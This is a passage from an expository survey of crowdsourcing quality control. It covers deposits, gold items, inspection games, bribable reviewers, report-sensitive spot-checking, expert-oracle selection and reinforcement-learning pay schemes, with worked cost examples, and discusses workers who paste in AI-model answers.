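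In the running example, the Prisoner's contract would require large deposits. Two workers answer the same 100 items, and careful work costs each of them $5. If one secretly works while the other submits empty answers, they disagree on about half the items, and the expert can settle the dispute by answering five of those for $10. The worker who betrayed the other has spent $5 and receives the other's deposit minus the expert's fee, so betrayal is profitable only if the deposit is more than $15. That is more than the $11.25 a careful worker expects to earn from the whole job, and platforms do not let requesters take money from workers. Requesters might be able to withhold pay already earned on previous jobs as a deposit, but only from regular workers.

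Two other differences make the transfer to crowd work harder. First, computers that run the same program correctly get the same result, so any mismatch proves that something is wrong, whereas two careful workers disagree on 18% of yes/no items. Second, a cloud client needs only a correct result, so it loses nothing if one provider copies the other's right answer, and the arbiter would find nothing to punish. A requester who pays for five independent judgments loses a great deal when workers copy, but an expert's check would not reveal the copying, because 90% of the copied answers would be right. A reward for reporting would therefore help against copying only if the person reporting it could supply other evidence, such as messages between the workers.

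### Workers who paste in AI answers

Limits on overlap and rewards for reporting assume that the workers depend on each other. Workers who each ask the same AI model don't need to share a batch and have nobody to report. Suppose 40 of the 100 workers in the running example paste in answers from a model that is 90% accurate and always gives the same answer to the same item. Even with random assignment, at least three of the five workers paste the model's answer on 31% of the items. The requester gets about 88 wrong labels instead of 17, although every worker is still 90% accurate.

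It is unclear how often crowd workers use AI to answer, and most of the evidence comes from free-text tasks. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 reported seeing AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers were missing some. These figures don't measure how many workers used AI. The paper also cites earlier estimates that 30–40% of crowd workers used AI to produce text, and that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using it for open-ended questions. Nine of the researchers surveyed said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

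The 44 researchers identified AI answers mainly by writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64%. About a third noticed very similar answers from several workers. Most of the researchers had expected workers to use AI, and about three-quarters of those took precautions, usually warnings or attention checks. Once they found AI answers, 57% excluded them, but 14% kept them without special treatment.

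These signals are of little use for labels, because a one-word answer like "yes" has no writing style. Similar answers do not help much either, since workers who are right should agree.

*Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* describes a way to score workers on short, free-text factual answers without ground truth. It treats the answers as votes and gives more weight to workers who agree with the others. With any such method, several workers who paste the same wrong AI answer would look like a consensus.

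### Scoring what the AI model could not have said

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt peer prediction to labels. The requester asks an AI model to answer the items too, then scores workers in three steps:

1. Sort the items by the model's answer, so that those it labelled "yes" are in one pile and those it labelled "no" in another.
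2. Within a pile, give a worker a point for agreeing with a colleague on the same item, and subtract a point if the worker's answer matches the colleague's answer to a different item in the pile.
3. Average the result over many pairs of items and over the piles.

Workers who paste the same model's answers say "yes" to everything in the "yes" pile, so they agree on different items as often as on the same item and score zero. Careful workers agree more often on the same item because they notice when the model is wrong. With a model that is 90% accurate, two careful workers in the running example agree on the same item 82% of the time and on two different items from the same pile 70.5% of the time, so they score 0.115. The ordinary correction for chance, which ignores the model, would give careful workers 0.32 and workers who paste answers 0.5.

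Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 3,459 social media comments that workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 comparisons of AI-written answers. They replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheats who pasted model answers, answered at random or mostly repeated the commonest label. The measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scores above a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than a coin. These are the averages when the AI cheats used GPT-4:

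| Method | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Comparisons of AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Agreement corrected for chance | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Corrected for chance and for the model's answers | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

On the comments, the new method barely improved on the ordinary correction for chance. On the comparisons, it did much better and was more reliable. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds it scored 0.77 or lower, while the other methods fell below 0.5 and ranked cheats above honest workers. Dawid–Skene often did better when there were no AI cheats, or when each cheat used a different model and so gave answers that stood out from the crowd. AI answers to half the items were usually enough for the new method to beat the ordinary correction.

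The method depends on guessing which model the workers use. When the requester used a different one, the AI-using workers' answers often remained clearly correlated with honest workers' answers after the correction. Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score with several candidate models and keeping the lowest. Even with the same model, a second independent sample did not remove all of the correlation. The researchers conclude that the method can catch workers who paste or guess on some items and work on the rest, but not someone who reads an item, sees the AI's answer and combines the two. Catching that person might take substantial checking against ground truth.

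The cheats were simulated, and all five models tested date from 2024 or earlier. When the model is more accurate, honest workers have less to add. In the running example, if the model is right 99% of the time, careful workers' scores drop from 0.115 to about 0.013. To cover five cents of effort, the requester would have to pay nearly $4 a point instead of 43 cents, and it would be very hard to measure such a small difference from zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reward the wrong thing if AI greatly surpasses people, and they intend it for tasks that are subjective or where human judgment is the standard.

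### What a gold item still proves

Passing a gold item shows that the submitted answer was right. It used to be reasonable to infer that a person had read the item, because reading it was the easiest way to get the right answer. Gold items still catch people who guess, and may catch those who use a poor model, but a capable model passes them as easily as a careful person does. Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that AI answers can get through standard quality checks.

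Suppose pasting a model's answer costs a worker one cent and the model is right 80% of the time. Under the effort condition, careful work then earns more than pasting only if the expected bonus for a right answer is at least $0.40 instead of $0.125, which raises the crowd's pay from $1,125 to $3,600. If the model is right 90% of the time, no bonus is large enough. If it is right more often than people are, a larger bonus gives workers a stronger reason to paste.

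Gold items that a reward model picks for their certainty, as Liu and colleagues propose, are the most affected by workers' use of AI, because another AI model is likely to get them right too. Such items can tell attentive answers from random ones, but they give almost no evidence of whether a person or an AI model answered.

Items that models get wrong are much more revealing. If a popular model is known to fail on an item, a careful worker still gets it right 90% of the time, while a worker who pastes that model's answer always gets it wrong. With a 90% accurate model, the expert has to read ten random items on average, for $20, to find one that the model gets wrong. With a 99% accurate model the cost is $200, and the item stops catching workers who paste answers once they switch to a model that gets it right. The expert can find these items more cheaply by reading only those on which the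 model disagrees with most of the crowd, as long as most of the crowd isn't using the model.

Whether pasted AI answers matter depends on what the requester is buying. On factual items, five copies of a model's answer are more accurate than five careful people once the model is right more than 99.1% of the time, but a requester satisfied with that accuracy can ask the model directly instead of paying a crowd. If the requester wants to know what people find offensive or which of two replies they prefer, the model's answer is not a substitute for theirs, however accurate the model is about facts.

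## Deciding how much to check and when to call the expert

An expert's answer costs $2 whether or not it reveals bad work, so how many to buy depends on how much undetected bad work would cost. Suppose each wrong label in the running example costs the requester $1, and there is a 10% chance that workers collude by agreeing on answers without reading the items.

If the whole crowd did this, half of the 2,000 labels would be wrong, and the requester would lose $1,000. With a 10% chance of collusion, the expected loss is $100. Each random item the expert answers has a 50% chance of contradicting the crowd's label. Assume that one contradiction exposes the collusion, and that the requester then withholds the workers' pay and spends it on a new crowd. With *m* checks, the expected cost in dollars is

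100 × 0.5^*m* + 2*m*.

| Checks | Expected loss from undetected collusion | Expert fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $0 | $100.00 |
| 1 | $50.00 | $2 | $52.00 |
| 3 | $12.50 | $6 | $18.50 |
| 5 | $3.13 | $10 | $13.13 |
| 6 | $1.56 | $12 | $13.56 |
| 10 | $0.10 | $20 | $20.10 |

The total is lowest at five checks. Each check halves the remaining loss, so the fifth saves $3.13 and the sixth only $1.56, which is less than the expert's fee. Because of this halving, the requester needs only a rough estimate of how likely collusion is. Two checks would be best if the chance were 1%, and seven if it were 50%.

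One contradiction doesn't prove that a crowd is careless, because even a careful crowd gets 0.9% of the labels wrong and would contradict the expert at least once in five checks about 4% of the time. Checking five more labels after any contradiction adds about $1.35 to the expected cost.

Now suppose that only one group of five workers might collude, on 100 items that all five answer. If they did, they would produce 50 wrong labels, so the expected loss is $5. A random check has a 5% chance of landing on one of their items, and it contradicts them half the time when it does. It saves about $0.13 on average and costs $2. Even if the requester were certain that such a group existed somewhere in the job, a random check would save only $1.25 on average.

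The result changes if the requester aims the check at the group's items. At a 10% chance that the group is colluding, the first such check costs $2 and halves the expected loss, saving $2.50. It is worth buying whenever that chance is above 8%. If all five workers agree on all 100 items, which careful workers would almost never do, the requester has good reason to put the chance well above 10%. At 50%, the expected loss is $25, and the requester does best with three checks, for a total cost of about $9 including the remaining expected loss.

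### What the whole job costs

A few checks are enough to catch a crowd that colludes, but giving workers enough incentive to work carefully takes many more. The workers' pay usually costs more than the expert. The table adds up pay, expert fees and wrong labels for several plans, assuming that nobody colludes and that workers either read every item or guess every item.

| Plan | Pay | Expert fees | Loss from wrong labels | Total |
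|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each item | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1 for each checked right answer, with 12.5% spot-checked | $1,125 | $500 | $17 | $1,642 |
| One bonus for getting eight of ten spot checks right | $531 | $400 | $17 | $948 |
| One bonus for getting eight of ten gold items right | $584 | $100 | $17 | $701 |
| The expert answers everything | $0 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

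If each wrong label costs only $1, paying for each right answer is more expensive overall than labeling by coin toss. The plan with gold items is cheaper than the coin toss once a wrong label costs more than about 70 cents, even counting pay for the ten extra answers each worker gives. If wrong labels are much more expensive, the requester should buy more labels from the expert after the crowd has finished. Sending the expert the 162 items on which careful workers split three to two costs $324 and corrects about 16 labels, so it pays for itself once a wrong label costs more than about $20.

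### Why some carelessness survives checking

These calculations treat the chance of collusion as fixed, but workers decide whether to collude based partly on how often they think the requester checks. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, lists arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion among the applications of these games.

In the example of the five workers who share 100 items, the requester pays them $10 each, or $50 in total, unless an inspection shows that they colluded. Reading the items costs the group $25 in effort. An inspection consists of five expert answers and costs $10, and for simplicity it always distinguishes a careful group from a colluding one. If the inspection finds collusion, the requester uses the $50 to hire replacements. If the requester doesn't inspect a colluding group, it gets about 49 more wrong labels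 than it would from a careful group.

| | Group reads the items | Group colludes |
|---|---|---|
| Requester inspects | Requester loses $10, group gains $25 | Requester loses $10, group gains nothing |
| Requester does not inspect | Requester loses nothing, group gains $25 | Requester loses $49, group gains $50 |

No fixed pair of choices by the requester and the group is stable. If the group always read the items, the requester would stop inspecting, and the group would start to collude. The requester would then always inspect, and the group would go back to reading.

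In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The requester inspects half the time, which makes reading and colluding equally profitable for the group. The group colludes about 20% of the time (10/49), which makes an inspection just worth its price. If all 20 groups behave this way, about four collude, two of those go uninspected, and the requester gets about 100 extra wrong labels. Fees and losses together come to $10 a group, or $200 for the job.

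Raising the stakes for workers doesn't reduce collusion. If the requester doubled the group's pay, it would need to inspect only a quarter of the time to keep the group indifferent between colluding and not, and it would cut its inspections to that rate. Groups would still collude 20% of the time, because that share depends only on what inspections and bad work cost the requester. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the share.

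### Announcing the rate and keeping to it

The requester does better by announcing its inspection rate in advance and sticking to it. If it commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time, every group prefers reading the items to colluding, and the requester pays an average of $5 a group for inspections, half of what it lost before. Von Stengel proves that this advantage holds for a broad class of two-by-two inspection games. The inspector commits to the same rate as in the equilibrium without commitment, and the inspected party complies instead of sometimes cheating. In *Inspection games*, a 2002 handbook survey, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir describe this kind of leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems.

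The requester is still tempted to skip checks once all the groups are reading. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, describes the same temptation for companies that audit reports, and notes that outsiders find it extremely difficult to monitor whether a company is following a random policy. Workers have the same difficulty monitoring a requester. If a requester honestly gives each of 20 groups a 50% chance of inspection, the number inspected will be between six and 14 in about 96% of jobs, so a requester who inspected only seven groups could plausibly blame chance.

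Workers may also discount what a requester tells them. *Strategic Information Revelation in Crowdsourcing Systems Without Verification* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) models a platform that announces how accurate its workers are, and finds that exaggeration can backfire when workers allow that the platform may be lying.

A requester can commit to inspections by paying the expert in advance for a set number of answers, since it then saves nothing by leaving them unused. It can also choose which groups to inspect using a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery draw that takes place after the workers submit, so that anyone can verify the choice. Gold items already provide much of this commitment because the requester pays for the trusted answers before the job starts and the software scores every gold item automatically.

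The requester can also hand the decision to someone else. In a model of income tax audits, *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can do as well as if it could fully commit to an audit policy by giving a manager authority over audits and a simple incentive scheme based on publicly observable totals. The government would do worse if it kept the authority and committed to the same totals itself. A crowdsourcing platform that runs the checks for its clients could take the manager's role, if it does not earn more by checking less.

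A fixed number of inspections creates a further problem when workers can count them. Suppose one regular group does 20 batches in a row, the requester has five inspections to use, the group notices each one, and being caught ends the arrangement. Under the best announced schedule in von Stengel's model, the chance of an inspection starts at 23%. The group reads the items as long as inspections remain, and colludes on every batch after the fifth inspection. If being caught costs the group as much as getting away with it gains, which is $25 either way here, the expected number of colluding batches is

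C(20, 6) / [C(20, 0) + C(20, 1) + … + C(20, 5)] ≈ 1.8.

Selecting each batch for inspection independently, with a fixed probability, avoids this final stretch because the group never knows that the inspections have run out. But it makes the expert bill unpredictable for the requester.

### Cheap auditors who can be bribed

Economists have studied auditing mostly for insurers, lenders and tax offices, which rely on reports that cost money to verify. In the standard models, verifying every report wastes money. It is better to skip the reports that nobody would gain by faking, such as a year without an insurance claim, and to verify some of the rest at random. Rewarding people whom an audit finds truthful can also help, for example by giving a bonus to crowd workers whose checked answers are right.

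A requester could ask experienced workers to review the others' batches for much less than the expert charges, but a group that has colluded can offer the reviewer a share of its pay. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager they audit, to external auditors, who are costly but honest. In its model, auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. Yet a larger punishment also raises the bribe the manager may offer, so it costs more to keep the auditor honest. The harshest possible deterrence is therefore not the best policy, even when punishments have no limit.

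In the running example, a colluding group would pay a bribe of up to $50 to avoid losing its $50. If a reviewer would lose $100 of future work when caught taking a bribe, the expert would have to recheck half of the batches the reviewer approved to make honesty the better choice. Without the reviewer, the expert could have inspected half of the batches directly, so the cheaper check saves nothing. A reviewer with $500 of future work at stake needs a recheck rate of only 10%. The risk of bribery limits the case for very large bonuses and very rare checks, because doubling the workers' pay also doubles the bribe.

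Some reviewers would never take a bribe, but the requester can't tell which. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), Kofman and Lawarree note that a reward for refusing bribes also goes to honest auditors, who would refuse anyway, while tolerating bribes weakens the deterrent.

### Letting the answer decide the check rate

When most items have the same answer, a lazy worker will give that answer, so it seems natural to check that answer most often. By default, *Mechanical TA 2* (2021), a system in which students grade one another's work, randomly picks which assignments teaching assistants check, but instructors can have it target high grades. Assistants can also choose to check more assignments, such as those where the student graders disagree.

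Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, worked out the best rates for a scheme with two possible grades. A student earns a reward *R* if the assistant checks the grade and agrees with it, and nothing otherwise. The requirement is that careful, honest grading must be each student's best choice whatever the others do. If *c* is the cost of grading carefully, the lowest workable rates are

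check rate for "yes" = (*c* / *R*) / (P(worker says "no" | expert says "no") − P(worker says "no")),

and the same with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

Suppose that 80% of the items in the running example are "yes" and the bonus is $1. A worker who always says "yes" is right 80% of the time and a careful worker 90%, so with a single checking rate the requester would need to check half of all answers. With separate rates, the requester checks 7.8% of the "yes" answers (0.05 / (0.9 − 0.26)) and 31% of the "no" answers (0.05 / (0.9 − 0.74)). A worker who always says "yes" or always says "no" then earns 6.25 cents an answer, and a careful worker keeps the same amount after the cost of effort. The expert's bill falls from $2,000 to about $810, and the workers' pay from $4,500 to $1,125.

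The rare answer gets more checks because workers earn nothing under this scheme unless they are checked, so those who always say "yes" seldom get a chance at the bonus. If unchecked answers earned the full dollar and workers lost it only by failing a check, the two rates would swap, and the requester would check the common answer more. That version supports the instructor's instinct to look at high grades, since a lazy student who gives a high grade loses nothing if it goes unchecked.

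The best scheme sometimes uses an expert's answer to check only some of the workers who judged an item. If one worker says "no" and four say "yes", the requester may consult the expert because of the "no" and still leave the "yes" answers unchecked. Checking everyone against the expert's answer would give people who always say "yes" more chances to earn, and Zarkoob and colleagues prove that the requester would then have to consult the expert more often overall.

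In the paper's example, with three graders per assignment, assistants had to look at 18% of assignments instead of 50%. With ten graders the figure rose to 23%, because someone was more likely to give the rare grade. When both grades are equally common, the method doesn't reduce the number of assignments assistants have to look at.

The scheme depends on knowing how common each answer is. If the requester sets the rates for 80% "yes" and the true figure is 90%, always saying "yes" earns 7.0 cents an answer, while careful work leaves only 4.1 cents. Balanced gold items avoid this risk, so they are better where the requester can make them. Essays have no trusted grade in advance, because each student writes a new one. Zarkoob and colleagues say the main open problems are jobs with more than two grades and jobs where the proportions are unknown.

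### Sending the expert where an answer tells the most

When the aim is to improve the labels and not to influence the workers, the requester can choose the expert's items after seeing the crowd's answers. Nguyen, Duong and colleagues, in *Minimizing Efforts in Validating Crowd Answers*, developed a procedure that picks one item at a time:

1. Estimate the labels and the workers' accuracy with the EM method, treating every expert answer so far as certain.
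2. Measure the uncertainty of each item, which is zero if one label is certain and highest if all labels are equally likely, and add it up over the job.
3. For each remaining item, calculate how much this total would fall, on average, if the expert answered it.
4. Send the expert the item with the largest expected fall, update the estimates, and repeat.

An expert's answer changes the estimated accuracy of every worker who answered that item, which in turn changes the estimates for other items. Checking a closely split item answered by five prolific workers may therefore settle many others, so the best item to send to the expert is not always the one with the closest vote.

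The procedure goes wrong if many workers are careless, since their answers distort the estimates that guide it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a second rule that chooses the item likely to expose the most careless workers, judged only against the expert's answers. A random draw selects between the two rules, and the chance of using the second is

*z* = 1 − e^−(ε(1 − *f*) + *rf*),

where *f* is the share of items that the expert has answered, *r* is the share of workers flagged as careless, and ε is how surprising the expert's last answer was. Early on, surprises matter most. If the expert has answered 5% of the items and overturns a label that the method thought was 90% likely, *z* rises to about 58%.

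The procedure was tested on five datasets of 100 to 800 items, with the recorded right answers standing in for the expert. On one dataset, 108 pictures of birds, more than 95% of the labels were right after the expert had answered 10% of the items. A simpler method that always chose the most uncertain item needed the expert to answer about 50% to do as well. At $2 an answer, the expert would cost about $22 instead of $108. Across the experiments, the procedure saved up to half of the expert's work, and in most cases the labels were close to perfect once the expert had answered 20% of the items.

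Nguyen and colleagues also compared paying an expert with buying more crowd answers. They assumed an expert costs 12.5 times as much as a worker, based on wages of $25 and $2 an hour. Each item started with 13 crowd answers. With the expert's help, removing all the remaining errors took a total budget equal to the price of 15 crowd answers per item. Without the expert, a budget equal to the price of 100 answers per item was not enough, because some of the extra workers were careless too. Buying more crowd answers was the better choice only when an expert cost about 100 times as much as a worker. In the running example, an expert costs about 18 times as much.

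With a fixed budget, the best plan used both the crowd and the expert. In one setting, an expert answer cost 25 times as much as a crowd answer, and the budget was 40% of the cost of having the expert answer everything. The labels were then most accurate when 75% of the money went to the crowd, which buys 7.5 crowd answers for each item and leaves enough for an expert answer on one item in ten.

In one test, five real experts checked crowd labels with a tool that showed them the crowd's answer. They made no errors on tweets, but 8% of their answers about scientific articles were wrong, and the crowd was wrong each time too. People who see the crowd's answer apparently tend to confirm it, so a requester would do better to hide it. Nguyen and colleagues instead re-estimated each label without the expert's answer and asked the expert to look again if the estimate differed from that answer. In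 simulations, this caught every mistake when 15% of expert answers were wrong and 79% to 88% of mistakes when 30% were.

These savings come from sending the expert to doubtful items, which lets colluders escape checking. The five workers who agree on all 100 shared items appear certain about every one, so the uncertainty rule would send the expert to honest workers' three-to-two splits instead. Workers who knew the rule would also gain by agreeing with each other. A requester who uses this method should keep some random checks so that workers still have a reason to read the items.

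Checking the answers of AI models poses the same problem of where to spend effort. *BudgetVerify* (Jenq and Shen, 2026) trains a small program to decide whether an AI model's answer to a financial question needs no check, a light check or a full check that solves the problem again. Its objective is to maximise the chance of a right answer minus a multiple of the checking cost, much like the total-cost calculation above. For all six models tested, selective checking produced large early gains in accuracy, then diminishing returns. In some cases it matched or beat fully checking every answer, possibly because full checks sometimes changed answers that were already right. The program was trained on 6,251 questions with known answers, which a requester short of trusted answers would not have.

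### Learning how to pay without any trusted answers

The methods so far need the requester to know how much pay would make effort worthwhile to the workers, or how accurate the workers are. A requester who posts work in many rounds could instead learn how workers respond. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, do this without trusted answers by combining truth inference with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and favours those that have led to higher rewards.

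In each round, a statistical method estimates the true labels and gives each answer a score, the estimated probability that it is right. The worker earns

*a* × (score − 0.5) + *b*,

where *b* is a fixed base payment. The learning program chooses the scale *a*, which is the same for everyone, and its reward is the estimated accuracy of the labels minus a multiple of the total pay. If the scores were accurate in the running example, careful workers would average 0.4 × *a* above the base payment and guessers nothing, so an *a* of 12.5 cents would just cover the five cents of effort. The program would have to discover that figure by trying different scales.

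Hu and colleagues found that standard inference methods, including EM, greatly overestimate label accuracy when workers do poor work. A learning program that relied on these methods would receive high rewards for paying workers too little, so they wrote a new one that starts from cautious assumptions about the workers and averages over many possible sets of true labels. Its estimates converge on the truth if most workers report honestly. This condition fails when most of the crowd colludes, the case that led Dong and colleagues to add an oracle.

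### A system that learns when to consult the oracle

Dong and colleagues use reinforcement learning too, but their program can also buy a look at the truth through the α-cost oracle. Its parts are as follows:

- **State:** what the program sees at each step, which is the estimated accuracy of every worker. The estimates come from EM unless the program calls the oracle.
- **Action:** a separate payment for each worker's next batch.
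- **Reward:** a running average of the accuracy of the labels minus a multiple of total pay.

The program has no separate action for calling the oracle. When it pays the lowest possible amount to more than a set share of the workers, the system treats the program as uncertain and calls the oracle at extra cost. The reward then reflects the workers' true effort.

Collusion is rare, so the program has few examples of it to learn from. Dong and colleagues train it on those examples more often. They assume that collusion makes the estimated accuracies jump suddenly, whereas changes in pay shift them gradually. The system stores past steps and replays each one with probability δ/Δ, where δ is how far the state moved in that step and Δ is the largest possible move. If a normal step changes each worker's estimate by 0.02 and an outbreak of collusion raises each from 0.9 to 1, the program replays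 the outbreak five times as often as a normal step.

They tested the system with labels that real workers had given in four datasets:

| Dataset | Question | Answers | Workers | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebirds | Does the picture show a blue bird? | 4,212 | 39 | 108 |
| Crowdsourced Amazon Sentiment | Is the review about a book? | 7,803 | 284 | 1,011 |
| Sentiment Popularity | Is the film review positive or negative? | 10,000 | 143 | 500 |
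| Weather Sentiment | Which of five categories fits this tweet about the weather? | 6,000 | 110 | 330 |

Dong and colleagues list Bluebirds with 108 workers and 38 tasks, which allows at most 4,104 answers. The table uses the figures from Nguyen and colleagues, who worked with the same pictures. Those figures give exactly 4,212 answers.

The experiment used real labels but simulated the workers' decisions. Each simulated worker had a cost of effort between 1 and 10, unknown to the program, and chose roughly the most profitable effort for the current step, ignoring later ones. The highest payment was 11. The workers colluded at fixed intervals and stopped only when every participant received the lowest possible payment.

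Without collusion, the system outperformed the method of Hu and colleagues on Bluebirds, with a platform score of about 270 against 200 at ten tasks a step and almost 1,400 against 500 to 600 at 50 tasks. On the Amazon reviews, the older method's average was not positive. Dong and colleagues credit the gain to paying workers individually. Their system also outperformed the older method without the oracle and without the extra replay, so these results do not show that the oracle is useful.

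The experiments with collusion address that question. On the Amazon reviews, with collusion every 150 steps, the full system did better than versions without the oracle or the replay. On the film reviews, it did about as well as a version that consulted the oracle at every step. On the weather tweets, it did best, because it had the benefit of the oracle without constantly paying for it. Removing either the oracle or the replay made those results worse.

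Raising the oracle's price harmed the results only moderately, but the frequency of collusion mattered more. On Bluebirds, over 800 steps, the system could handle workers colluding every 150 steps, about five times in total. It did much worse when they colluded every 50 steps or every ten. Dong and colleagues explain that the program then has too little time between episodes of collusion to balance paying for effort against stopping collusion.

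### What the simulations leave out

In the simulation, dropping pay to the minimum both ends collusion and triggers the oracle that detects it. But very low pay gives real workers, whether colluding or honest, no new reason to start reading the tasks. A platform that couldn't tell the two groups apart would have to cut everyone's pay. Under the effort condition, careful workers would then guess for that round, and some of the best might leave.

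Workers could also use the trigger to work out when no check is coming, because the platform posts payments before the work begins and calls the oracle only when it is paying many workers the minimum. If workers shared what they were being paid and found that nearly everyone was earning normal pay, they could safely collude in that round. The simulated workers do not do this because they consider only the current payment. In the inspection game, checks deter collusion because workers can never rule one out.

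Dong and colleagues argue that the program approximately reaches an equilibrium, because the platform's score levels off by the end of training. This shows that the program has stopped changing the outcome, but it gives little evidence about whether a group of workers could profit from a strategy that the simulation did not allow.

Learning also takes a long time. The experiments ran for 600 or 800 steps, while a requester who posted the running example's 2,000 items 50 at a time would finish in 40 steps. The method suits a platform with a steady stream of similar jobs better than a single requester. Even then, the platform would have to train it on simulated workers or accept poor results while it learned from real ones.

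Dong and colleagues compared their trigger with never using the oracle and with always using it, but they also left out the simplest alternative, a few random checks in every round. When everyone in the running example colludes, five random expert answers cost $10 and reveal the collusion 97% of the time. If that check cost about as much in each round of the simulation, the learning program would have to beat a very cheap rule that a requester can announce in advance without letting workers predict which answers will be checked.
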